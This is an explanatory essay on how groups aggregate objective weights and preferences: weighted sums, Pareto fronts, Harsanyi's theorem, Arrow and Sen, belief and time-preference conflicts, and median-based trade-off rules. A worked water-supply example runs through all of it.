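# Agreeing on objective weights across a group: shared utility functions and Pareto fronts

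## Objectives, weights and the Pareto front in one example

In a multi-objective group decision, several people must choose together among options that they judge by more than one objective. For example, a council choosing a water supply wants low bills and a healthy river. AI developers face the same kind of problem when they train a model on ratings from people who disagree. Very often, the people involved agree on the objectives but disagree about how much each one should count.

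From there, a group can proceed in two broad ways. It can give each objective a weight, a number for how important it is, and take the option with the highest weighted total. Or it can leave the weights open, find the options that no other option beats outright, and choose among those. Both approaches rely on a few ideas, which one small invented example can introduce.

### Six water plans

A town must choose among six water plans. Its engineer has scored each plan from 0 to 100 on cost saving and on river health, and everyone accepts the scores. Plan F is the present arrangement. Three groups have a say, each with two weights that add up to 1. Businesses put 0.7 on saving and 0.3 on the river, residents 0.55 and 0.45, and anglers 0.2 and 0.8. A group's total for a plan is the sum of the plan's two scores, each multiplied by the group's weight for that objective. Plan A scores 90 on saving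 and 10 on the river, so its total for businesses is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66.

| Plan | Saving | River | Businesses' total | Residents' total | Anglers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 66 | 54 | 26 |
| B | 70 | 45 | 62.5 | 58.75 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 51.5 | 52.25 | 54 |
| D | 30 | 85 | 46.5 | 54.75 | 74 |
| E | 10 | 95 | 35.5 | 48.25 | 78 |
| F (present) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

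Businesses want A, residents want B and anglers want E. Nobody has the facts wrong.

This weighted sum is the standard tool of multi-criteria decision analysis, which governments use for choices like this. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, classes it as a "compensatory" method, meaning a good score on one objective can make up for a bad score on another. This is how A gets 66 from businesses despite a river score of 10.

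The weighted sum is valid only if the value of points on one objective does not depend on the score on another. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual since replaced by newer guidance, gives a restaurant example. Most people choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but they choose the wine to suit the dish, so their preferences among wines do not meet this condition. Similarly, if a resident says that saving money is worth little to her while the river stinks, no pair of weights can express her view.

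Agreeing on the scores also takes more than agreeing on the engineering, because a score includes a judgment about how much each improvement matters. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, raising a call centre's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points out of 100, while raising it from 180 to 200 is worth about 10. The invented town has already settled such judgments, but real towns often have not.

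### Dominance and the front

Plan F can be ruled out before anyone discusses weights. B saves more than F (70 against 40) and leaves the river healthier (45 against 40), and C also beats F on both objectives. An option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so B and C each dominate F, and B's weighted total will exceed F's under any positive weights. Among the other five plans, saving falls and river health rises at every step from A to E, so none of them dominates another. The Pareto front is the set of options that no available option dominates, which here is A, B, C, D and E.

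A dominated option is easy to miss. In the manual's example, a family scores seven toasters on six criteria and weights the scores without noticing that the Philips is at least as good as one of the Kenwoods in every respect and better in three. They could have eliminated that Kenwood before doing any calculations.

But an option on the front is not necessarily better for everyone than one off it. A and E are on the front, and F, the present arrangement, is not. Yet anglers, who give A 26 and F 40, would rather keep F than switch to A, and businesses would rather keep F than switch to E. F is off the front because B and C are available. If the town could build only A or E, F would be on the front too.

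Dominance also depends on having the full list of objectives. F is what the town already has, so it needs no building work. If residents remember that they also care about dug-up streets, F might be the best option on this third objective, and then nothing dominates it. The same problem can arise in the civil service guide's method, where analysts assess cost separately from the criteria. The guide therefore warns them not to discard an option as dominated until they have looked at its cost.

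### What a weight means

The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between their scales. Businesses put 0.7 on saving and 0.3 on the river, so they value one point of saving as much as about 2.3 points of river health (0.7/0.3). For residents the figure is about 1.2, and for anglers it is 0.25. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off this way, as how much a decision maker must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another.

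The three favourites follow from the three rates, which are the river points each group requires for each point of saving given up. Moving from A to B gives up 20 points of saving for 35 points of river, a rate of 1.75. Businesses require 2.3, so they stay at A. Residents require only 1.2, so they move to B. They stop there because going on to D gives up 40 points of saving for 40 points of river, a rate of 1. Anglers continue through D to E because even the last step, at a rate of 0.5, gains twice the river points they require.

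The rate holds between *points*, so it depends on what a point stands for. Suppose 100 points of saving means £10 million a year, and a new engineer redraws the scale so that 100 points means £20 million. The plans are the same, but every saving score halves. Residents who keep their weight of 0.55 on saving now get 39.5 for B and 46.5 for D, so their favourite changes from B to D. To express the same view as before, they would have to raise that weight to about 0.71. The manual compares this to thermometers. Fahrenheit and Celsius both have a range from 0 to 100, but a Celsius degree is nine-fifths the size of a Fahrenheit degree.

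"The river matters most" is not yet a weight, because it fits both a river weight of 0.6, which selects D, and one of 0.8, which selects E. To set the weight, the group must decide how much money a given improvement in the river is worth. In *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), British officials forbid analysts to derive weights from importance alone. Their example is a family buying a car. Safety is important, but it should carry a low weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe. The toaster family had the same argument. Fred, the father, cared most about even toasting, until his daughter pointed out that every toaster on the shortlist already toasted more evenly than average. The family gave evenness 15 points out of 100 and price 30, though Fred was still unhappy about it afterwards.

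The usual remedy is swing weighting, in which people compare the full change from worst to best on one objective with the same change on another. This gives the weights a meaning, but a modest change in them can still change which option wins. In the 2024 guidance's worked example, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. If one of the four weights rises from 50 to 60 per cent and two others fall by 5 percentage points each, the second option wins by 83 to 82.5.

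### Utility and lotteries

The totals in the table treat each plan's results as certain, but actual results depend on rainfall, builders and the price of energy. The town is therefore choosing among something closer to lotteries. In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. A person whose preferences fit the function prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

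The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses three holidays to show how to derive utilities from preferences. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the odds varied until she has no preference. If that happens when Cardiff has a three-in-four chance, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent this, as do 1, 4 and 5, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

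For the anglers, A is the worst plan, with a total of 26, and E is the best, with 78. B's total of 50 is about 46 per cent of the way from A's to E's. If these totals are utilities, an angler should be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 46 per cent chance of E and a 54 per cent chance of A. A cautious angler may well refuse that lottery unless the chance of E is raised to 70 per cent, in which case B has a higher utility for her than its weighted total suggests. The manual therefore distinguishes *value*, which people score without considering lotteries, from *utility*, which also reflects their attitude to risk. The totals in the table are values, and they can be used as utilities only for people whose choices between lotteries would match them.

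With either kind of number, only differences are meaningful. An angler who gains 20 points going from C to D and 4 points going from D to E values the first change much more. Her 78 for E is three times her 26 for A, but this doesn't make E three times as good. Utility measures how strongly someone pursues one thing compared with others. As the LessWrong entry *utility function* explains, someone who pursues chocolate ice cream isn't doing so to obtain a separate thing called utility.

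### Weighing objectives and weighing people

The question "Which weights should the town use?" covers two kinds of weights. A pair of objective weights sets how much saving should count relative to the river. Even an angler who owned the whole river and decided alone would need them. A set of person weights sets how much the businesses' satisfaction should count relative to the anglers', and the town needs these only because there is more than one party.

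Utilities do not determine person weights. Two people can rank the three holidays the same way and accept exactly the same lotteries, even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other would see it only as the least bad option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that utility functions by themselves don't allow meaningful comparisons between people. In the water example, all three groups give F a total of 40 because F scores 40 on both objectives and each group's weights add up to 1. The equal totals don't show that the groups are equally content with F.

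The gap matters as soon as someone adds up the columns. The three totals sum to 175.25 for D and 171.25 for B, so D leads. Halving all the anglers' numbers changes no choice that any angler would make, but it puts B ahead of D by 146.25 to 138.25. To decide between these two rankings, the town needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgment of how much one person's gain matters against another's loss, and the scores in the table don't provide one.

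Choosing an objective weight can also set person weights implicitly. Suppose a facilitator proposes averaging the three groups' weights on saving, which gives about 0.48. Ranking the plans by this average gives exactly the same order as adding up the three columns, so the facilitator has given each group an equal person weight, regardless of its size. The old manual says that setting weights raises the question of whose preferences count most, and calls the choice "ultimately political".

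D does not dominate F, because D saves less money (30 against 40). Yet all three groups prefer D to F, businesses by 46.5 to 40. Because every group gains, person weights make no difference, and the town can prefer D to F without comparing people. It still has to consider what the groups want, because the scores alone do not settle the choice.

### Weights first or front first

The first strategy is to fix the weights and then optimise. The town agrees on a pair of objective weights, computes a weighted total for each plan and builds the one with the best total. This yields a single answer, and it still works if an engineer proposes a seventh plan or a computer has to search thousands of designs without a council meeting for each one. However, people must commit to an exchange rate between the objectives before they know which plans are available, and a modest shift in that rate can change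 the result.

The second strategy is to compute the front first and choose afterwards, which requires the town to agree only on the objectives and the scores. The town strikes out F and debates the other five plans rather than the weights. Similarly, the manual recommends that groups that cannot agree on weights carry two or more sets forward in parallel, since people can sometimes agree on an option while still disagreeing about the weights. In the table, businesses lose only 3.5 points under their own weights by moving from A to B, and anglers lose only 4 under theirs by moving from E to D, so the dispute might narrow to B against D without anyone changing their weights.

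The town might also get stuck there, because the front contains five plans, the town can build only one, and different rules for choosing lead to different plans. Choosing late doesn't avoid the trade-off either, since a group that picks B over A has traded 20 points of saving for 35 points of river, even if it never wrote down an exchange rate. But the second strategy does allow a choice that the first doesn't. A town looking at the whole front can settle on C, which no pair of weights would rank first.

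## Theorems on whether a group can have one utility function

The facilitator ranked the town's plans by averaging the three groups' weights, but could have held a vote or handed out points instead. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for turning each person's ranking of the options into a group ranking can work in general. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) sets out his four conditions for such a rule. The rule must give an answer for every possible set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two, which economists call independence. And nobody may be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the group always follows. Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more options.

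Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose one voter ranks x above y above z, a second ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so majority voting gives no ranking. In the town, B beats every other plan if each group has one vote, but Arrow wanted a rule that works whatever people prefer.

### Strength of preference

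Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. In the anglers' ranking, the large gain from C to D looks the same as the small one from D to E. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds for rules that use the utility numbers, so long as nobody can compare one person's utility with another's.

The problem comes from independence, which doesn't let the group use a third plan when it ranks A and B. The anglers give A 26 and B 50, but their scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so 0 and 1 would do just as well, as would 0 and 1,000. With only two plans, the gap shows only which one they prefer. Its size means something only when compared with a gap involving a third plan. For example, going from A to B gains the anglers 24 points, and going from B to E gains them 28. Without that comparison the group has only the rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies again. *Interpersonal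 Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) quotes Sen's comment that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", where cardinality is the economists' word for measurable strength of preference.

Comparing utilities between people does help. Roberts reports that if the group can compare only one person's gain with another's loss, the only rules that meet the other conditions rank options by a weighted sum of utilities, apart from ties. If the group can compare only levels, so that it knows who is worse off but not by how much, it must rank options by the utility of one person under each option, such as the worst off.

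Many economists now think a group can avoid the impossibility result by dropping independence, and they see this as separate from allowing comparisons of utility between people. For instance, the group could scale each person's utilities so that their best option is 1 and their worst is 0, then add them up. Baccelli argues that the two approaches are less separate than they look, because dropping independence amounts to allowing some comparisons between people.

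### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow and Sen studied rules that must cope with every possible set of preferences. John Harsanyi, another economist, asked a narrower question in 1955. He took one group, whose members have whatever preferences they have, supposed that the group already ranks its options sensibly, and worked out what form that ranking must take. He made three assumptions:

1. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
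2. The group ranks lotteries by expected utility too.
3. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists the four requirements behind the first two assumptions. First, a person must be able to compare any two lotteries. Second, her preferences must not form a cycle. Third, if she prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both must not change that preference. Fourth, if she ranks three lotteries as best, middle and worst, she must prefer some mixture of the best and the worst to the middle one, and prefer the middle one to some other mixture of those two.

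From the three assumptions it follows that the group's utility W for any lottery p is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W(p) = a₁u₁(p) + a₂u₂(p) + … + aₙuₙ(p) + b

The numbers a₁ to aₙ are person weights, and none is negative. The constant b doesn't affect the group's choices. If the group also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the person weights can be positive. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, also state a weaker version, in which the group only has to be indifferent between two lotteries when everyone in it is, and some weights may be negative.

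An example shows why other formulas fail. Suppose the groups' totals in the table are utilities, and the town scores each plan by the lowest of its three totals, to protect whoever does worst. A then scores 26, E scores 35.5 and F scores 40. All three groups would prefer a coin toss between A and E to F, since the toss gives businesses 50.75 on average, residents about 51 and anglers 52, while F gives each group 40. But the town's scores for A and E average 30.75, so it still chooses F over the toss.

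A defender of the town could answer that the coin leaves one group badly off whichever way it lands. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the third assumption for outcomes that are certain but reject it for lotteries. Anyone who takes that view can also reject the weighted sum.

### Why the weights must exist

The proof is geometric. For any two lotteries, p and q, we can list each member's gain in utility from moving from q to p, followed by the group's loss on its own scale. For the town's three groups, this gives four numbers, which locate a point in four-dimensional space. Because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities that go into it, the points for all pairs of lotteries form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it.

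The third assumption keeps this set out of one region, where no member loses and yet the group's loss is above zero. That region is convex too. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary runs between any two convex sets that do not overlap. (In two dimensions the boundary is a line, and in three it is a plane.) Here the boundary supplies a coefficient for each member, c₁ to cₙ, and one for the group, c₀, none of them negative, such that every point in the set satisfies

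c₁ × (member 1's gain) + … + cₙ × (member n's gain) − c₀ × (group's gain) ≤ 0

Moving back from p to q turns every gain into an equal loss, which flips the sign of the left-hand side. The left-hand side must be zero or less in both directions, so it must be exactly zero. This means c₀ times the group's gain always equals the weighted sum of the members' gains. When there are finitely many outcomes, a sharper form of the separation theorem guarantees that c₀ is not zero. Dividing by c₀ then gives Harsanyi's formula, with a₁ = c₁/c₀ and so on.

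### Where the weights come from

The formula still leaves four plans possible for the town. With equal person weights, the town's weight on saving is about 0.48, the plain average of the three groups' weights, but with unequal ones it can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. The best plan is A if that weight is above about 0.64, B if it is between 0.5 and 0.64, D if it is between a third and 0.5, and E if it is below a third.

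Businesses (54.5 to 51.5), residents (56.75 to 52.25) and anglers (62 to 54) all prefer a coin toss between B and D to C. A group that meets the theorem's assumptions therefore cannot rank C first. This argument does not apply if the town refuses to decide by lottery.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a second proof, by substituting one lottery for another, which makes it clearer why the theorem does not determine the weights. Ann and Bob each like bananas best and coconuts least. Let the group's utility be 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. The outcome in which Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut falls between these. Call its utility w, and call the utility of the reverse outcome v. If Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s, the group's utility for giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry is aw + sv. So Ann's weight is w, the group's judgment of how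 good it is to please Ann completely and Bob not at all. The proof takes w from a ranking the group already has, so a group that has yet to make that judgment cannot get it from the theorem.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, with that person's tastes, and who therefore averages everyone's utilities. To average them, the observer has to decide whether being an angler under plan A is worse than being a business owner under plan E, and by how much. Equal weights follow once someone has put all the utilities on one scale, but the town lacked that interpersonal comparison.

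### Near-unanimity and indecision

Real groups sometimes overrule their members slightly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows a group to rank x below y even when every member finds x at least as good as y, but by no more than a margin ε on the group's utility scale. He proves that a group stays within this margin exactly when its utility function is within ε/2 of some weighted sum of its members' utilities on every lottery. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, a group that never overrules its members by more than 4 points is always within 2 points of a weighted sum.

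The equivalence also measures how far a rule is from any weighted sum. The town that protected its worst-off group overruled everyone by 9.25 points when it chose F over the coin toss, so no weighted sum can stay within 4.6 points of the town's scores. But the result rules nothing out if ε is as large as the whole range of the group's scale. It also relaxes only the third assumption, since Nascimento still requires the group and its members to rank lotteries by expected utility.

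Danan and colleagues relax a different requirement, that people can rank every pair of lotteries. In their version, an undecided member has a set of utility functions instead of one, and prefers lottery p to lottery q only when p has higher expected utility under every function in the set. The group also has a set, made up of weighted sums of its members' functions. If it keeps a range of person weights, it can be undecided even when its members are not. A group with a single set of weights is the case Harsanyi studied. A group that keeps every possible set of weights ranks two options only when its members are unanimous, which leaves it with the Pareto front of their utilities and no way to choose from it. Agreeing on a range of weights falls between fixing the weights and keeping the whole front.

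### Utility and welfare

Harsanyi offered his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that the utilities in the theorem come from choices among lotteries and need not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have a total of about 3.2. The sum of well-being is the same in both cases, but the group prefers the first. The group meets all of Harsanyi's assumptions but, unlike utilitarianism, gives priority to the worse off.

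The objection affects which plan the town chooses. The cautious angler would give up B for a lottery between E and A only if the chance of E reached 70 per cent. If all anglers are like her, and the town keeps their scale running from 26 for A to 78 for E, then B's utility for them rises from 50 to 62.4. Added across the three groups, B now gets 183.65, while D gets at most 179.25, even if anglers think it as good as E. With equal person weights, the town therefore switches from D to B because anglers dislike risk, even though they prefer D. Their dislike of gambling does not seem to be evidence of how much they gain from either plan.

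Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" ever named a precise quantity that utility could fail to match. She compares well-being to the size of boxes in a warehouse. Workers can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could refer to length, area or volume. On this view, choices among lotteries supply a measure where none existed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss other candidates, including the number of years in one state that would be as good as one year in a better state, and the number of just-noticeable steps in pleasure.

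The town can use Harsanyi's formula without resolving this dispute, because it needs only a ranking of plans, not a theory of welfare.

### One set of weights for many choices

Harsanyi assumed that the group already has a utility function. *A fungibility theorem*, an essay by the LessWrong user Nisan, does not need this assumption. Nisan credits the result to Stuart Armstrong. The theorem starts from a list of values, such as one's own welfare, one's family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, and a set of policies in which a random choice between two policies also counts as a policy. Any policy on the Pareto front of the expected values maximises some weighted sum of them with non-negative weights. The values can be people's utilities or a single person's objectives, so the theorem applies to both kinds of weight.

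Wei Dai, another LessWrong user, objected in the comments that the weights depend on which options are available. Suppose the council must supply two valleys, and the scores in the table apply in each. The first valley can have only A or B, and the second only B or D. To treat both groups fairly, the council lets businesses decide for the first valley and anglers for the second, and they choose A and D. Neither choice is wasteful on its own. But choosing A over B requires a weight on saving above 0.64, while choosing D over B requires one below 0.5, so no single set of weights gives both.

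Nisan replied that if people can assign probabilities to the choices they will face, and can commit themselves in advance, they really make only one choice, a policy that covers all of them. This is a strong reply in the case of the valleys. Using different weights in the two valleys leads the council to build A and D, which together bring 120 points of saving and 95 of river health. If the council instead builds B in the first valley and tosses a coin between B and D in the second, it gets on average the same saving and 110 points of river health, and every group is better off.

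But the council has to foresee its choices, agree on their probabilities and bind its successors, and a different forecast could require different weights. The reply also doesn't answer Wei Dai's second point. If the council finds its weights by searching the whole front for a policy that everyone can accept, it has already chosen the policy, and the weights add nothing to that decision. Another commenter suggested that the weights might still be useful afterwards for instructing an agent that acts for the group.

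The list must also contain the right values. One commenter imagined a person choosing between 1,000 units of either food or water and 100 units of each. She would survive for a day with the first option and about 100 days with the second, yet any weighted sum of food and water favours the 1,000 units. Her list should have included survival, because how much food is worth to her depends on how much water she has.

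### Agreeing for opposite reasons

All of these results assume that everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose instead that, leaving residents aside, businesses are 90 per cent sure the town has usable groundwater and anglers are 90 per cent sure it doesn't. A survey next year will settle the question. Someone proposes a contract to build A if the survey finds groundwater and E if it doesn't. The alternative is to build B for certain.

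| | Businesses | Anglers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 62.5 | 50 | 112.5 |
| Contract, at each group's own odds | 62.95 | 72.8 | 135.75 |
| Contract, at even odds | 50.75 | 52 | 102.75 |

Businesses value the contract at 0.9 × 66 + 0.1 × 35.5 = 62.95, slightly better than B, and anglers value it at 72.8, far better than B. Both want to sign because each expects to win. If the town weights them equally and forms its own belief between theirs, with a probability of groundwater anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, the contract's total for the two groups is at most 111.35. That is below B's total, so the town prefers B and overrules them both.

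In this one case the town could go along with its members by giving anglers more weight and adopting odds close to theirs, but no such adjustment works across all possible bets. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), Mongin (1995) and others established the general result. As Danan and colleagues summarise it, once people and the group each act on their own probabilities, an impossibility result replaces Harsanyi's theorem unless everyone holds the same beliefs. Allowing people to be undecided does not remove this obstacle, since Danan and colleagues' own theorem concerns lotteries with agreed odds.

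These conditions cannot all hold, and one option is to drop the requirement that the group have beliefs of its own. In Keeney's *Foundations for Group Decision Analysis* (2013), each member analyses the options separately, and may even consider different events and consequences. The group then adds up the members' expected utilities, with weights that reflect both interpersonal comparisons and each member's importance or power. This method corresponds to the second row of the table, where the town signs. The decision respects unanimity, but it relies on two sets of odds that cannot both be right.

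Adding up in this way also commits the town to changing its person weights later, in effect multiplying each group's weight by the probability that the group gave to what actually happened. If the survey finds groundwater, businesses end up with 0.9 and anglers with 0.1, which puts the town's weight on saving at 0.65 and makes A the best plan. If it finds none, the person weights swap, the weight on saving drops to 0.25 and E is best. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proved in 2017 that when members hold different beliefs, any policy that is Pareto-optimal as judged by each member's own beliefs must shift weight over time towards whoever predicts the group's observations better. Everyone can accept such a policy at the start, since each member expects to be the better predictor, but whoever turns out to be wrong may well want to renegotiate.

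In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) points out that when whoever acts for the group knows more than its members do, following their bets gives the group a worse result. For example, if the town's engineer knows that the odds are even, she can see that the contract is worth 102.75 in total and B is worth 112.5. Pitis concludes that people should put effort into bringing their beliefs together. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had shown in 2004 that a group can average both its members' utilities and their beliefs if it must follow their unanimous preferences only on bets whose odds they all accept. Under that condition, the town would be free to refuse the groundwater contract, because its members disagree about the odds.

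### Different patience

Pitis's main result is about time. A discount factor is the share of its value that a benefit keeps when it comes one period later. In his example, an agent who values both work and play chooses one each day. A day's play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so tomorrow's play counts half as much as today's. A day's work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The total discounted value of work and play is 3.00 for working every day, 3.20 for playing today and working every day after that, 3.18 for playing today and tomorrow and then working every day, and 1.00 for playing every day.

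The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same numbers and again prefers to put work off for a day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans, even though each of its two aims is consistent on its own.

Pitis proves that fixed weights cannot avoid this when discount factors differ. He adds consistency over time to Harsanyi's assumptions, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's preferences. Suppose two members have fixed weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and the group has discount factor γ. Member 1's utility tomorrow has weight w₁γ₁ in the group's total today. But if the group applies the same weights tomorrow and then discounts the result, that weight is w₁γ. Consistency requires the two to be equal, so γ₁ = γ. The same argument gives γ₂ = γ, so both members must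 have the same discount factor.

The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each period, the group multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor. In the example, the weights on play and work both start at 1 and fall to 0.5 and 0.9 after a day. Playing for another day before working is then worth 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. It only needs to track one number for each objective, not its whole history.

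Under these weights, the more patient side gains control over time. Suppose the town could rebuild its water supply every year at no cost, and that businesses and anglers start with equal person weights but have yearly discount factors of 0.8 and 0.95. A consistent plan would use D for the first six years and E from then on. In the seventh year, a new council that again gave both groups equal weight would want to keep D, and could fairly ask why an old agreement should bind it. This conflict would not arise if there were one correct discount factor that everyone ought to use, a possibility that Pitis leaves open.

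He proposes a compromise, "historical discounting", in which the group blends its inherited weights with new ones in every period. He tests it on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to want an occasional day off. If the inherited weights make up 95 per cent of the blend, the agent plays on the first day, works for 23 days, and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.163 by the standards of the first day, compared with 3.200 for the plan that binds the agent forever. The agent is no longer perfectly consistent over time, but its later wishes count and it loses little of what it wanted at the start.

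## How a group can agree on weights, exactly or within a range

By Harsanyi's theorem, a group that meets certain conditions ranks its options by a weighted sum, but it does not supply the weights. The obvious way to get them is to ask people which trade-offs they would accept, then combine the answers or let people negotiate. The answers depend partly on how an interviewer asks the questions. Suppose, though, that the town's three groups know their own weights and can state them.

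### Means and medians

The groups' weights on saving are 0.7, 0.55 and 0.2. The mean is about 0.483, which makes D the best plan. The median is 0.55, which makes B the best. So the town has to agree on whether to use the mean or the median before it can choose a plan.

Taking the mean gives each group a reason to exaggerate. If businesses claim a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.7, the mean rises to 0.583 and the town builds B, which is worth 62.5 to businesses by their true weights, against 46.5 for D. Residents also prefer B to D, and they could get it on their own by claiming anything above 0.6. Anglers would presumably respond by claiming 0. Once businesses claim 1 and anglers claim 0, residents, the group in the middle, decide the result because they can set the mean anywhere from a third to two thirds. They get their true weight of 0.55 by claiming 0.65, so all three stated weights are false.

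The median stays at 0.55 when businesses claim 1.0, because residents are still in the middle. Businesses could move it only by claiming less than 0.55, which would give the river more weight. *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) gives the general condition, that preferences are single-peaked. This means each voter has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they lie from it on either side. The median then wins a majority vote against any other value, and no set of voters can all gain by misreporting together. Preferences in the town are single-peaked. As the town's weight on saving rises from the anglers' 0.2, the best plan changes from E to D to B to A, and anglers like each plan less than the last.

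The median would be the same whether anglers gave saving a weight of 0 or 0.54. A rule that ignores how far people are from the middle can't be manipulated by exaggerating that distance, but it also can't respond when one group has much more at stake.

Even when every group reports its weights honestly, rescaling an objective can change which option the mean selects. Suppose the engineer redraws the river scale so that 100 points stands for twice as much improvement, which halves every river score. To express the same views, businesses must now put about 0.54 on saving, residents 0.38 and anglers 0.11. Their mean is now 0.34, which selects B over D by 38.8 to 38.2. Each group had to double its river weight to offset the halved scores, then shrink both weights so they add up to 1 again. Anglers, who care most about the river, had to shrink theirs the most. Averaging weights therefore gives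 the groups an equal say only relative to a particular pair of scales. The median selects B on both scales.

A geometric mean also avoids the problem. The groups value a point of saving at 2.33, 1.22 and 0.25 points of river. The geometric mean of these three rates, which is the cube root of their product, is 0.89, and this selects D whichever river scale the engineer uses. However, this method is even easier to exploit because a rate has no upper limit. If businesses claim a weight of 0.99, their rate becomes 99, the geometric mean rises to 3.1 and the town builds A, whereas the most they could get by lying under the ordinary mean was B.

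People often care how others fare, and their preferences about this imply a rate at which one person's gain makes up for another's loss. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) sets person weights by taking the geometric mean of these rates across the whole population. The result is the same if each district first combines its residents' rates and the districts then combine their results in proportion to population, which is not true of medians. The paper acknowledges a serious worry that society inherits its members' prejudices, so anglers will get a low weight if most of the town looks down on them.

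### When medians contradict each other

A group with two objectives has one trade-off to agree on, but a group with three has three, and the median answers to these can be inconsistent with one another. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with three voters who compare the harm done by clearing forest, burning petrol and creating rubbish.

| | Gallons of petrol as bad as one unit of forest | Bags of rubbish as bad as one gallon of petrol | Bags of rubbish as bad as one unit of forest |
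|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's tradeoffs are consistent. For voter 1, clearing one unit of forest is as bad as 100 gallons of petrol, a gallon is as bad as 2 bags of rubbish, and the unit of forest is as bad as 100 × 2 = 200 bags. But the medians for these three comparisons are 200, 2 and 300, and 200 × 2 is 400, so no single set of weights matches all three. Suppose a project would clear one unit of forest and prevent 350 bags of rubbish. The project is worthwhile if the forest counts as 300 bags, as in the direct comparison, but not if it counts as 400, as the two comparisons with petrol imply.

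Conitzer and colleagues therefore look for a consistent set of trade-offs that departs as little as possible from what voters said. Their distance-based rules score each candidate set by adding up the gaps between the set's figure and each voter's figure for every pair of activities. The set with the lowest total wins. With only two activities, such a rule picks the median of the voters' figures.

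The rules differ in how they measure a gap. The linear rule subtracts one figure from the other. Here it selects 200, 1.5 and 300, with a total gap of 602.5, over 200, 2 and 400, with a total gap of 702. This matches both medians that involve forest, where the figures run into hundreds and a miss can add a lot to the total, but not the median for petrol and rubbish, where the figures are between 1 and 3.

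But those sizes depend on the units. If the voters measure forest in square centimetres instead of square metres, every figure involving forest becomes 10,000 times smaller. Voter 1's 100 gallons becomes 0.01, for example. The rule now penalises missing the forest medians much less than missing the other median, so it selects 0.015, 2 and 0.03. Changing the unit for forest has moved the agreed trade-off between petrol and rubbish from 1.5 to 2.

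The logarithmic rule measures a gap as the difference between the logarithms of the two figures, so that what counts is their ratio. Being out by a factor of two costs the same whether the figures are 100 and 200 or 0.01 and 0.02. In symbols, changing units multiplies both the voter's figure t and the candidate's figure x by some constant k, and

|log(kx) − log(kt)| = |log x − log t|

because log k appears in both terms and cancels. It also makes no difference whether voters state gallons per unit of forest or units of forest per gallon. Conitzer and colleagues prove that this is the only distance-based rule that always picks the median when there are two activities and scores every comparison the same in any units.

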